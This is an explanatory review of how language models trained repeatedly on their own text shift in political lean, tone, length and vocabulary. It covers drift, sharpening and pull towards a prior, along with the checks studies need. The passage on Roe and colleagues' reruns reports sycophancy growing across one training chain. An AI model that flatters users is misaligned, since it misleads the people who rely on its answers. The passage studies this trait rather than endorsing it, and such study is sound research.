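# Measured directional shifts in language models trained repeatedly on their own text

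## What happens when a language model is trained on its own text, and what can be measured?

Recursive training means training a language model on text that an earlier model wrote, then using the new model's text to train the next one. Developers sometimes do this on purpose, to get more training data than people have written. It also happens by accident, because web pages collected for training include some that models helped to write. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a survey of 900,000 English web pages first seen in April 2025. An automatic detector flagged 74.2% of them as containing some AI text, though the figure is rough because detectors make mistakes.

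Most research on language models trained repeatedly on their own text has tested whether the models get worse. A smaller group of experiments has also measured whether their output shifts to the political left or right, towards a more positive or ruder tone, or towards longer texts or plainer vocabulary.

### From training to text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine these probabilities, until it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller and more specific body of text, such as tweets, and makes the model's output more like that text. Most experiments that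 repeatedly train models on their own text use fine-tuning because pretraining costs far more. Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts a text, and it is lower when the model gives higher probability to the tokens in that text.

The model supplies only probabilities. A decoding method turns them into text by picking a token, appending it and running the model again to get the next set of probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several partial continuations, extends each one, and retains those with the highest overall probability. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities.

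Temperature controls how often the model samples less likely tokens. If the model's raw score for token *i* is *u_i*, then at temperature *t* the token's probability is exp(*u_i*/*t*) divided by the sum of exp(*u_j*/*t*) over all tokens *j*. If there are only two tokens to choose from, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, the model picks the likelier one about 99% of the time at temperature 0.3 and about 72% of the time at 1.5.

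Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* how much the decoding method affects the generated text. They gave GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. The model repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over with beam search, and produced nonsense about "Bolivian Cavalleros" with plain sampling. They attributed the nonsense to tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, which each have a tiny probability but together get picked too often. To fix this, they proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold.

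A decoding setting ordinarily affects one answer, but its effect compounds when each model is trained on text from the previous one. A phrase to which the model assigns 80% probability fills 99% of the relevant places in text sampled at temperature 0.3, and the next model learns the 99% rate. This process, in which common outputs become more common because decoding or training favours them, is called sharpening.

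A steady, repeatable change can come from a decoder setting, which can even determine the change's direction. Liu and Han had eight open models of one to three billion parameters write text into a shared pool, fine-tuned each model on the pool, and repeated this for five generations. Their decoder penalised any token that had already appeared in the passage. Function words such as "the", "of" and "and" are the most repeated tokens in writing. Their rate fell from 211 to 78 per 1,000 words in the basic version of the experiment, where all eight models contributed equally, and it fell in every generation of every version that used the penalties. Without the penalties, the rate started at 302 and rose in each of the next four generations. This version ran only once, but the reversal is hard to attribute to chance.

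### One turn of the loop, and its variants

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small pretrained model on 8,000 human texts from one source, such as tweets by US senators. This was generation 0. The model then wrote posts for a common pool. The number of posts depended on the synthetic share, which is the fraction of newly added text written by a model. With a share of one quarter, the model wrote 1,000 posts and the researchers added 3,000 freshly drawn human posts.

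For generation 1, the researchers took a new pretrained model, fine-tuned it on 4,000 posts drawn from the pool, and had it write the next 1,000. They ran a sequence of 20 such generations, called a chain, with five random seeds, and scored 250 generated texts per generation. For each generation, they picked the pretrained model from four different families so that no single model's quirks could affect the whole chain.

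Studies differ in how they treat earlier text. In the harshest setup, model text replaces all of it, so no model from generation 1 onwards trains on human writing. A gentler setup mixes some human text into every round. In a third, text accumulates, with each round's output added to a pool that still contains the original text. Kovač and colleagues combined mixing with accumulation, but each of their models saw only a fixed-size sample of the pool.

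Prediction error depends heavily on whether new text replaces the old text or is added to it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch in every round. Even their original data came from models, since they started with TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When new stories replaced old ones, error on held-out stories rose from round to round. When stories accumulated, error stayed level or fell. Accumulation also enlarges the dataset, so they tested replacement with a dataset that grew at the same rate, and error still rose, but more slowly. With replacement, error rose faster at temperature 0.3 than at 1.0, as we would expect from sharpening.

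Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that replacement is unrealistic because older text remains available after a model is trained. That seems right. But they also point out that researchers had linked replacement and accumulation only to prediction error, not to other forms of collapse such as the loss of rare content. A chain of models that accumulates text may keep its error low while its tone or politics still changes.

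Experiments also differ in where each generation's weights come from. In a restarted chain, every generation begins from the original pretrained model, so only the text carries changes forward. In a continued chain, every generation begins from the previous generation's weights, so small shifts can accumulate in the weights as well as in the text. Liu and Han restarted their models each time, and the models did not move closer to the one that wrote most of the pool. They suspect that such movement requires something that accumulates from round to round, as the weights do in a continued chain, but they did not run a continued chain to test this. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no leading commercial model whose developers had started from its predecessor's weights, so restarted chains are closer to how companies pretrain models. Results from one kind of chain may not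 apply to the other.

### The five properties and the instruments

The properties followed here are political lean, sentiment, toxicity, length and lexical diversity, which is how varied the words and phrases are across a set of texts. Kovač and colleagues list a way to measure each. They tracked political lean across the generations and used the other four mainly to describe the human training text.

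| Property | Instrument in Kovač and colleagues | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Political lean | Judge model (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct) | 0 = radical left, 100 = radical right, −1 = not political |
| Sentiment | Word list (the sentiment analyser in NLTK, a language-processing toolkit) | −1 = very negative, 1 = very positive |
| Toxicity | Trained classifier (Detoxify) | Probability from 0 to 1 |
| Length | Count | Average number of characters |
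| Lexical diversity | Word and phrase counts | Share of distinct words in a text; overlap between texts |

A trained classifier learns from examples labelled by people, such as comments marked rude or harmless. It may misclassify text unlike those examples, and text from the tenth generation of a loop can be very unlike them. A word list gives each word a fixed score and combines the scores, with a few rules for cases such as negation. This method is transparent but misses irony. A judge model is a general-purpose language model that is given the text and a written question, such as how left-wing or right-wing a post is. Counts require no judgement once someone has decided what to count.

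Scores from judge models need the most caution because they look precise. Kovač and colleagues checked their judge of writing quality against human ratings of short stories and found a correlation of about 0.52, similar to that of an earlier judge. This makes its scores usable for averages over many texts but weak evidence about any single text. The appendix that reports this check also includes the judge's prompt for political lean, but no comparison with human ratings of political lean.

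Even automatic measures can give conflicting results about whether models converge. Liu and Han measured the distances between their eight models' texts using encoders, which are programs that turn a text into a list of numbers that can be compared. With one encoder, the average distance fell from 0.101 to 0.021 over five generations, so the models seemed to converge, but with another it stayed flat.

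### Model collapse, and why spread is not average

The best-known experiment on training a model repeatedly on its own text is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues circulated in 2023 and published in *Nature* in 2024. It did not measure politics or tone. The term "model collapse" comes from this paper, though LeBrun and colleagues had studied training on model-written text as early as 2021, according to *A Tale of Tails* (2024). Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a degenerative process in which generated data pollutes the next generation's training set. In early collapse, the model loses information about rare events. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. Other researchers have used the term more loosely, and Schaeffer and colleagues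 found eight definitions in 28 papers. Here it means the loss of quality and variety that researchers report in models trained repeatedly on model-written text.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on that text from 115 to 34. They then split the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block using five-way beam search, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset. They tested two versions of the process, one that used no human text after the first round and one that kept a random 10% of the original text, and ran each five times.

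Performance on real Wikipedia articles fell noticeably when the models were trained without human text, but only slightly when 10% of the human text was kept. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with Revival architecture. The sample from generation 5 is a list of languages, and the one from generation 9 is about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Over the generations, the models wrote more passages to which the first model would have assigned high probability, along with a few that it would never have produced.

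Two features of the design limit what the experiment can show about directional change. Beam search favours probable text, and Holtzman and colleagues found that it produces text far more predictable than human writing, so part of the shift towards likely passages may come from the decoding method. The starting weights are also unclear. According to one passage, each training cycle starts from a pretrained model; according to another, later generations start from the model that performed best on the original task. Schaeffer and colleagues add that in the 2023 version perplexity rose, then fell and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level, which does not count as collapse under several of their eight definitions.

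Rare words can disappear even when the decoder works correctly, because a finite sample can miss them by chance. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) calculates this effect for a toy model that only counts words. A word with frequency *p* is missing from a new batch of *M* words with probability (1 − *p*)^*M*, which is about 37% for a word that appears once in 10,000 and a batch of 10,000 words. If the new batch replaces all the old text, a missing word never returns in this model. Modern models leave a little probability on every token, so a missing word can return.

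Yet the word's expected share does not change from one generation to the next. The word vanishes in some runs and becomes more common in others, and these changes cancel out over many runs, even though each run loses variety.

The same split appears when the data are numbers drawn from a bell curve and each generation refits the curve to a sample from the last one. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the spread shrinks to zero while the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues traced that growing distance to random drift in the centre of the curve, not to the shrinking spread.

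In real text, rare content often falls mostly on one side of the average. Suppose 90 of 100 posts score 50 on the political scale and the other ten score 90, so the average is 54. If those ten drop out, the average falls to 50, and the output appears to have moved left even though no post became more left-wing.

A reported change in an average can therefore be one of three things. It is a directional shift if the average moves the same way each time researchers rerun the chain and most of the texts shift with it. It is random wander, caused by finite samples and the randomness of training, if the average moves in different directions across reruns. It is a by-product of narrowing if the average moved only because rare texts disappeared, which can look as consistent across reruns as a directional shift.

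## How can a consistent direction be told from noise and from narrowing?

An average can change over generations because of random wander, because of sharpening, or because the model favours a particular value and every generation brings the text closer to it. Each cause leaves its own pattern in the data, and simple models show what to look for. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, similarly describe recursive training as a random walk in which the sample size sets the length of each step and the estimation method sets the direction and any bias.

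### Random wander

Suppose the political scores of a model's texts follow a bell curve, or Gaussian, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, which measures how widely the scores spread. In each generation, a new model sees *n* texts from this curve, adopts their mean and standard deviation, and writes from the new curve. Its mean is

*m*_new = *m* + (*s*/√*n*) × *z*

where *z* is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since *z* is as likely to be negative as positive, the step has no preferred direction. With a spread of 20 points and 100 texts, a typical step is 2 points.

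The spread also tends to shrink if the new model estimates the variance, *s*², by averaging the squared distances from its sample's mean. The expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/*n* in each generation, because a sample lies a little closer to its own mean than to the mean of the curve it came from. After *k* generations the expected variance is *s*₀²(1 − 1/*n*)^*k*, where *s*₀ is the initial spread.

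The steps add up to a variance of *s*₀²[1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*k*] in the mean across many repeated chains. On average, the texts within each chain lose the same amount of variance. In the long run, all the texts in a chain score nearly the same, and the final mean varies between chains as much as individual texts did at the start. If the scores start around 50 with a spread of 20, one chain might end with every text near 30 and another with every text near 70, but the average over many chains would still be 50.

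Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, plotted 25 chains of this kind with 100 samples per generation. The spread went to zero in all of them, while the means settled at different values. Their variance formula divides by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the expected variance constant. Nearly every chain still loses its spread, but a few very wide ones keep the expected variance from falling. The variance of the mean then grows by *s*₀²/*n* per generation without limit, so an expected value over all possible chains may match hardly any actual chain.

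Random steps are easy to mistake for a trend because they accumulate. Each generation starts from where the previous one ended, so an early step carries into every later score. With 100 texts per generation and an initial spread of 20, a typical chain is about 6 points from its starting mean after ten generations. In one chain out of 16, the first five steps all go the same way by chance. If a study follows five unrelated properties through a single chain, there is a 28% chance that at least one of them moves in the same direction for the first five generations. The usual significance test for a line fitted through the scores does not correct for this, because it treats their errors as independent.

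Rerunning the chain is a better test. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained a trait into a first model, then trained each new model on its predecessor's answers. Superstitious optimism grew in one chain, but when they reran that chain ten times from the same first model with new random seeds, none of the reruns reproduced the growth. Sycophancy grew in another chain, and five of ten reruns reproduced that growth, which suggests that its first model was prone to it. When they retrained the first model as well, no rerun of either chain reproduced the growth.

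The same reasoning applies to counts. If a share *p* of the texts is right-wing and the next model is trained on *N* texts, the share moves by a random step with standard deviation √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). For a share of 20%, this is 4 percentage points with 100 texts and 0.6 points with 4,000. Suresh and colleagues also ran 25 chains that started at 20% and drew 100 samples per generation, and every chain ended at 0% or 100%. The probability of ending at 100% equals the starting share, so the average over many chains stays at 20%.

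Random sampling causes only slow drift when samples are large. Suresh and colleagues proved that a word which occurs *r* times in the original data is still present after *k* generations with probability at least 1 − exp(−*r*/*k*). For a word that occurs ten times, that is at least 63% after ten generations. If each generation trains on 4,000 texts and the share of texts with some feature rises from 20% to 40% in ten generations, sampling is a poor explanation, since it would typically move the share by about 2 points.

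But sampling is only one source of chance, so the formulas give a minimum for the noise. The order in which a model sees its training texts, for example, can affect everything it later writes, and taking more text from that model does not average the effect out.

Researchers who study how human languages change use similar reasoning. *Neutral evolution* (2011) takes as its null model a process in which nothing favours one variant over another, so change has no preferred direction. To claim that something does favour a variant, researchers must show that this explains the data better than the null model does.

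### Sharpening

Sharpening can change the shares of different categories of text without any element of chance. Let *p_i* be the share of texts in category *i*. In each round, the new share is *p_i*^*a* divided by the sum of *p_j*^*a* over all categories *j*. The shares stay the same if *a* is 1, while common categories gain at the expense of rare ones if *a* is greater than 1.

Suppose 20% of a model's posts are left-wing, 35% are centrist and 45% are right-wing, and *a* is 1.2.

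| Round | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| 1 | 18% | 35% | 47% |
| 3 | 13% | 34% | 53% |
| 5 | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| 10 | 1% | 17% | 82% |

The posts move steadily to the right only because right-wing posts were the largest group at the start. Nothing in the formula favours them for being right-wing. If the left had started with 45% and the right with 20%, the same process would have moved the posts to the left at the same speed.

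Each round raises the ratio between any two categories to the power *a*. There are 2.25 right-wing posts for every left-wing one at the start and about 7.5 after five rounds.

Low-temperature sampling has exactly this effect when a single token decides the category. Sampling at temperature *t* corresponds to *a* = 1/*t*, so *a* = 1.2 is a temperature of about 0.83. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used a similar default temperature, 0.8, in an experiment with two seven-billion-parameter models. The correspondence is looser for traits that depend on many words, such as political lean.

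In the example, the posts shift in one direction and narrow at the same time. If a left-wing post counts as −1, a centrist one as 0 and a right-wing one as 1, the average rises from 0.25 to 0.52 over five rounds, while the standard deviation falls from 0.77 to 0.64. Repeated runs would show the same thing, so agreement between them cannot establish that the model favours the right. Reporting the median instead of the mean does not help either, because more than half of the posts are right-wing by round 3, which moves the median from the centre to the right.

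Repeated runs move in different directions only when two categories start out nearly tied. In each run, chance gives one category a small lead, and sharpening enlarges it. Half the runs might then end up mostly left-wing and half mostly right-wing. Their average would show no change even though every run had moved a long way, so a study should plot individual runs as well as the average.

### Pull towards a resting point

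In the third model, the average moves a fixed fraction λ of the way towards a value *c* in each generation:

*x*_new = *x* + λ(*c* − *x*)

The value *c* is the resting point. After *k* generations, the remaining distance from it is (1 − λ)^*k* times the original distance, so the movement is fastest at first and then levels off. If *c* = 50 and λ = 0.2, a chain that starts at 80 reaches 74 after one generation, about 60 after five and about 53 after ten. A chain that starts at 30 reaches 34, about 43 and about 48 after the same numbers of generations.

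The chain that starts from conservative text moves left and the one that starts from left-wing text moves right, although the process is the same. Someone who ran only one chain would report that recursive training moves models in that chain's direction.

The main reason to expect a resting point comes from research on iterated learning, in which each learner learns from examples that the previous learner produced. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out what happens when the learners are Bayesian. Such a learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every language the data might come from before the learner has seen any data. After hearing some utterances, the learner multiplies each language's prior probability by the probability that this language would produce those utterances, then rescales the results to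 add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities. The learner then picks a language at random, with each language's chance equal to its posterior probability, and uses it to produce utterances for the next learner.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that such a chain converges to the prior. Whatever language the first learner spoke, the probability that a later learner speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability as the chain grows longer. Their intuitive explanation is that the first learner's data affect the next few learners, while the prior affects every learner. Once the chain has reached the prior, it stays there. If the learners' languages occur with their prior probabilities, their utterances are on average what a new learner would expect, so on average they do not shift the new learner's probabilities.

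With only two languages, the theory gives the pull formula exactly. Let *q*₁₂ be the probability that a learner who hears language 2 acquires language 1, and let *q*₂₁ be the probability of the reverse. If *x* is the probability that the current learner speaks language 1, the probability for the next learner is *x*(1 − *q*₂₁) + (1 − *x*)*q*₁₂. Rearranging gives λ = *q*₁₂ + *q*₂₁ and *c* = *q*₁₂/(*q*₁₂ + *q*₂₁). A language is common at the resting point *c* if learners often switch to it and rarely switch away.

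In one worked example, the prior gives language 1 a probability of 60%. The two languages agree in half of all situations, 5% of utterances contain an error, and each learner hears only one utterance. The formula gives a λ of about 0.6. After five generations, the probability of language 1 is within one percentage point of 60%, whichever language the first learner spoke.

If the learners in the same example always adopt the most probable language instead of drawing one at random, language 1 ends up with a probability of about 95%. It would also end up there with a prior of 55% or 90%, because the amount of error and the overlap between the languages now determine the result. Such learners can therefore turn a slight preference into a near-universal one. In general, Griffiths and Kalish expect chains of these learners to settle around the peak of the prior.

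Kalish (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, reports an experiment in which people learned the relation between two quantities from earlier participants' answers. The experiment confirmed that such chains of learners converge on the learners' own biases. According to Guo and colleagues, the participants arrived at a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever relation the first person saw.

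### From Bayesian learners to language models

Griffiths and Kalish describe the prior as everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to learn, including data from other areas. For a language model fine-tuned in each generation, the prior would include what the model learned in pretraining. A restarted chain should then move back towards the kind of text the pretrained model tends to write.

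Ren, Guo and colleagues extended the theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). In their account, each generation learns from its predecessor's examples, may go through a filter that rules out some hypotheses, and then produces new examples. They assume that every generation picks the most probable hypothesis. After enough generations, all the probability gathers on one hypothesis, typically a local peak of the prior among those that pass the filter. The model's range of answers therefore narrows as the chain approaches that hypothesis.

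Most of Ren and colleagues' tests passed examples from one generation to the next in the prompt, without changing any weights. In one test, the model had to work out which of five objects turned on a light. There were 243 possible rules, and the models' uncertainty about the rule fell almost to zero over the generations. To create a preference, the researchers called one object "screen" and added a sentence to the instructions about turning off the screen after the experiment. They tried six strengths of this hint. When the starting examples gave weak evidence about the true rule, the probability that the screen was "off" went to 1 in five of the six cases.

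Another test by Ren and colleagues helps to separate a pull from sharpening. A model invented acronyms, starting from 20 examples, 2 to 10 of which were common English words. When at least 4 of the examples were common words, such words made up 92% to 98% of the acronyms at the end. When only 2 were, their share at the end was 44%, though it varied widely. Common words started in the minority in every case except the tie at 10, so sharpening of these two categories would have made them rarer. Their rise fits a pull towards words the model already prefers. Ren and colleagues also tested response length in a model whose weights did change.

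Several assumptions have to hold for this theory to predict what a chain of trained models will do.

The learners must share the same prior and learning method. Guo and colleagues met the first condition by restarting every generation from the same pretrained model. Kovač and colleagues drew each generation's model from four families. If those families tend towards different values, the resting point changes from one generation to the next, and the chain should move towards a mixture of those values, with some extra noise. In a continued chain the assumption does not hold at all, so there may be no fixed resting point.

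The learners also have to be Bayesian, or close to it. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses chains of prompts to find out what models expect by default, but warns that neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners. If they are too far from ideal, the chain may lose information about the original data and collapse instead of settling at the prior. Guo and colleagues call their own use of the theory a structural correspondence rather than a mathematical equivalence, which seems the right degree of confidence. It is also unclear whether fine-tuning is more like drawing a hypothesis at random or picking the most probable one, and these make the chain settle at different points.

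Every hypothesis must also remain reachable from every other. If a chain can enter a state it cannot leave, the starting text can permanently determine the outcome. Riis's word-counting model has this problem. A language model avoids it in principle, but an opinion it expresses once in a million posts is effectively lost.

Finally, each learner must learn only from the previous one, because even a moderate share of fresh human text can keep a chain far from *c*, the value it would otherwise settle at. Suppose a quarter of each generation's training text is human text with an average score of 80, and the rest comes from a model with *c* = 50 and λ = 0.2. The training text settles at about 69 and the model's output at 65, whereas without human text both would settle at 50.

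The amount of training text in each generation also matters. In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, Chazelle and Wang (2016) point out that a chain of Bayesian learners eventually passes on only what the learners already believed, and show that a slight, steady increase in the length of training can prevent this. Xu and colleagues show that random drift can be limited in a similar way. If the sample size doubles every generation, the error in the estimated mean never exceeds twice the error of the first estimate from real data.

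The point where a model settles can depend on how it generates text as well as on how it learns. *Hierarchy of Scales in Language Dynamics* (2015) distinguishes production biases from learning biases in human languages. In a language model, the decoder is part of production, which is why Liu and Han's penalties could reverse the shift in function words.

### Comparing the patterns

| | Random wander | Sharpening | Pull towards a resting point |
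|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across repeated runs | None: about half move each way | High, unless the leading categories start nearly tied | High when runs start from the same side of the resting point |
| Dependence on the starting value | The start sets the average result over many runs but not the direction of any one run | The category that is largest at the start takes over | The start decides the direction, and different starts end in the same place |
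| Change in spread | Shrinks within runs while the runs move apart | Shrinks within runs | May shrink, stay the same or grow |
| Plateau | When a run has lost nearly all its variety | When one category makes up nearly all the text | At the resting point, possibly with variety intact |

A consistent pull toward the prior can increase the spread of outputs, because a chain of models that converges to its prior recovers the prior's full variety. For example, if researchers fine-tune a model on very uniform text, later generations may write more varied text than the first.

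The most informative experiment is to change the starting text. If a chain that starts with 45% right-wing posts and 20% left-wing ones moves to the right, researchers can swap the two shares and run it again. Sharpening is the likelier cause if the output now moves to the left, but if it still moves to the right, the model is probably biased towards right-wing text. Kovač and colleagues varied the lean of the human text in their work on senators' tweets, which makes this kind of comparison possible.

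Guo and colleagues varied the starting text in this way when they measured how consistently similar meanings appeared in similar sentence structures. In chains that began with ordinary text, the score rose to 0.47 by generation 3 and fell to 0.31 by generation 10. In chains that began with artificial text whose grammar was completely regular, it started higher, at 0.52, rose to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. The similar final values suggest that the starting text mattered little by then, although ten generations are too few to show that the scores had stopped changing. The rise and fall do not fit a single pull with a constant λ, which can only move a value in one direction.

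Real chains can combine all of these processes. With a pull of λ = 0.2 and random steps of 2 points, repeated runs eventually stay within about 3 points of the resting point most of the time. Without the pull, the same steps would scatter the runs by about 10 points after 25 generations. Checking whether the differences between runs level off or keep growing therefore gives evidence about a pull, even when every run looks irregular.

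A directional shift can also occur together with narrowing. In Ren and colleagues' theory, for example, the text loses variety as it moves towards the answer the model favours. A fall in variety therefore does not rule out a directional shift, but researchers have to show that the average would have moved even if variety had not fallen.

### The checks a study needs

A study can tell a consistent direction from noise and from narrowing if it has repeated runs, a control chain trained on human text, a comparison with generation 0, full distributions as well as averages, a separate score for coherent output, and a second instrument for measuring the shift. Readers can also use these checks to judge how much weight to give reports such as the one that GPT-2 grew more politically biased when trained on its own text.

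Each repeated run has to repeat the whole chain. Each generation depends on the last, so twenty generations of one chain provide only one observation of its overall direction. By chance alone, five runs all end on the same side of their starting value one time in 16, and ten runs do so one time in 512. Kovač and colleagues' and Guo and colleagues' experiments each used five runs, which is enough to notice a large effect but not to establish a small one by agreement alone. Guo and colleagues plotted every run beside the average, and they warn that a nominal 95% confidence interval from five runs contains the true value only about 81% to 83% of the time with their method. Roe and colleagues' reruns also show that keeping the same first model can preserve a quirk of that model, so the point where the repetition begins matters.

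A control chain follows the same procedure but trains every generation on fresh human text. Kovač and colleagues included such a condition, with a synthetic share of zero. Its scores still change between generations because of sampling, randomness in training and measurement error, and in their study also because the pretrained model changes. If the chain trained on model text moves no more than the control, these same sources of variation are enough to explain its movement. If the control also moves steadily, something other than the model-written text is the cause.

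Shifts should be measured from generation 0 because fine-tuning a model once on human text already changes what it writes. After that first round, a model may already be further left than the senators' tweets it learned from, and comparing the last generation with the tweets would count that difference as an effect of repetition. Kovač and colleagues therefore divided their quality and diversity scores by the values at generation 0. For political lean, subtracting the generation 0 value makes more sense, since 50 on their scale means neutral and a ratio of two scores has little meaning. The generations in between also need to be shown, because otherwise a rise and fall like the one Guo and colleagues found would look like a simple decline.

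The full distribution of scores shows which texts account for a change in the average. Researchers can report the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. On a left-to-right political scale, if all three move right by a similar amount, most of the output has shifted. If only the 10th percentile moves right, left-wing posts have become rarer or more moderate. When texts fall into distinct groups, as in the sharpening example, the share of texts in each group is easier to interpret. For a score such as Kovač and colleagues' political lean, researchers should also report the share of posts that are not political. Otherwise, the average may change only because a different set of posts receives a score.

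Incoherent text can receive extreme scores. In one of Roe and colleagues' chains, their judge model rated the final answers close to the maximum for superstitious optimism, although they were mostly repeated lucky emojis. Scoring only coherent texts keeps such output from being mistaken for a stronger opinion, but it can also bias the result. If right-wing posts become incoherent more often than left-wing ones, removing the incoherent posts moves the average to the left. Researchers should report results both with and without incoherent texts and state how many they removed.

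A second instrument guards against errors specific to the first. In some of their chains, Guo and colleagues kept only the passages that a judge model rated highest. That judge belonged to the same family as one of the models that wrote the text and might have favoured that model's style, so they repeated the check with a judge from another family. Two judge models trained on similar text may still make the same mistakes, so the best second instrument works differently from the first. Guo and colleagues also ran chains that kept a random 70% of the passages, to separate the effect of selecting good text from that of having less text.

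A measure can even improve because the text has become worse. Guo and colleagues used one that compares how far apart sentences are in meaning with how far apart they are in structure. When the sentences all become alike in both, the two distances can match more closely and the score can rise. The researchers therefore tracked the variety of meanings and the variety of structures separately.

### Why the highest score overstates growth

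A study with all these checks can still overstate growth if it picks the highest score in each chain. Roe and colleagues compare every later model with the first one that has the trait, on a scale of 1 to 100. They count a chain as showing growth if its highest score from the fourth cycle onwards is at least 15 points above that first model's score. They chose 15 points to stay above the noise in their judge's scores.

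The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, because its random error is likely to be positive. Suppose a trait does not change, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 8 points. A single score, chosen in advance, is at least 15 points too high about 3% of the time. The highest of seven scores is that far off about 19% of the time. Random wandering in the trait itself has the same effect. After ten random steps, the average position across chains is still the starting point, but the highest point a chain reaches along the way is on average two typical steps above it.

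Growth also looks more common than decline when researchers use the highest score to detect growth but do not use the lowest to detect decline. It is safer to decide, before looking at the results, to use the final generation's score or the average of the last few. Researchers can also apply the same rule to control chains and count how often it falsely detects growth. In Roe and colleagues' case, the error biases the results against their conclusion that growth is rare when each model starts afresh and simply learns to imitate its predecessor's text. They found growth to be rare even with a rule that tends to exaggerate it.

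## Does vocabulary become less varied in every chain?

Vocabulary narrowed steadily in an early experiment that tracked it across generations. In later experiments, it stayed stable in some chains, and a common measure of variety rose in one. Much of the difference between these results comes from how the models sampled text and whether the measure counts repetition within one text or across many.

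### Measuring variety

The type-token ratio divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. If a model writes "the cat sat on the mat", the text has five different words out of six, a ratio of 83%. If it also writes "the cat sat on the rug", the two texts together have six different words out of twelve, or 50%.

Distinct-*n* applies the same division to sequences of *n* words. Each text has five two-word sequences, and both contain "the cat", "cat sat", "sat on" and "on the". Together they have six different sequences out of ten, so distinct-2 is 60%.

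Self-BLEU measures how much each text overlaps with the others, so a high score means low diversity. It comes from BLEU, which compares machine translations with human ones. Five of the six words and four of the five two-word sequences in the cat-and-mat text also occur in the other text. A simple version of the score multiplies these two shares and takes the square root, which gives 0.82. Self-BLEU averages these scores over all the texts. Researchers often report 1 minus self-BLEU, here 0.18, so that a higher number means more variety.

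Semantic diversity is how much texts differ in meaning, measured as the average distance between pairs of embeddings, the lists of numbers that an encoder produces from texts. "The cat sat on the mat" and "A feline rested upon that carpet" have high lexical diversity because they share no words, but low semantic diversity because they mean nearly the same thing.

The type-token ratio and distinct-*n* also depend on text length, because longer texts reuse common words. The type-token ratio is 100% for "the cat sat on" but 83% for "the cat sat on the mat", which repeats "the". A fair comparison therefore needs texts of equal length.

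### Summaries, abstracts and stories

In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a Meta model with 350 million parameters, on three tasks: summarising news articles, completing the abstracts of computational linguistics papers, and writing stories from short prompts. Each model then generated a replacement for every human text in the training set, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of OPT-350M on the replacements alone. They trained six models per task, numbered as generations 0 to 5 of a restarted chain. (This team is different from Guo, Wu and Yiu, who studied sentence structure.)

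They also measured syntactic diversity, the average distance between the grammatical structures of sentences. Each cell in the table gives the percentages for human text, generation 0 and generation 5.

| Task | Type-token ratio | Distinct-3 | 1 − self-BLEU | Syntactic diversity | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 7.36 → 5.99 → 3.66 | 81.1 → 68.5 → 49.2 | 73.3 → 74.6 → 65.3 | 3.17 → 1.65 → 0.82 | 46.6 → 47.2 → 46.6 |
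| Abstracts | 3.09 → 2.06 → 1.69 | 75.0 → 48.3 → 29.5 | 71.0 → 64.2 → 57.5 | 4.52 → 3.80 → 4.10 | 40.4 → 39.4 → 37.1 |
| Stories | 2.23 → 0.84 → 0.61 | 70.6 → 44.2 → 38.6 | 67.0 → 61.6 → 60.3 | 4.84 → 4.23 → 1.96 | 43.7 → 41.4 → 42.5 |

Type-token ratios this low imply that the calculation pools thousands of texts. If it covers all 15,138 test stories, the human versions contain about 50,000 different words, the generation 0 versions about 19,000 and the generation 5 versions about 14,000.

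The type-token ratio, distinct-2 and distinct-3 fell in every generation on every task. The direction is consistent, but the measures overlap and the researchers report no repeated chains. A fall in lexical diversity shows only that vocabulary narrowed. It is not evidence that the models favour any particular vocabulary, because random sampling and sharpening both remove uncommon words, whatever those words are.

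The other measures were less regular. Syntactic diversity in the abstracts rose from 3.80% to 4.94% by generation 2, above the human level, then fell. Semantic diversity changed by only a point or two on each task. Guo, Shang and colleagues found that the texts stayed varied in meaning while the sentences within them became less coherent. This loss of coherence may partly explain why semantic diversity held up, because they measured it between randomly drawn sentences, and unrelated sentences are far apart in meaning.

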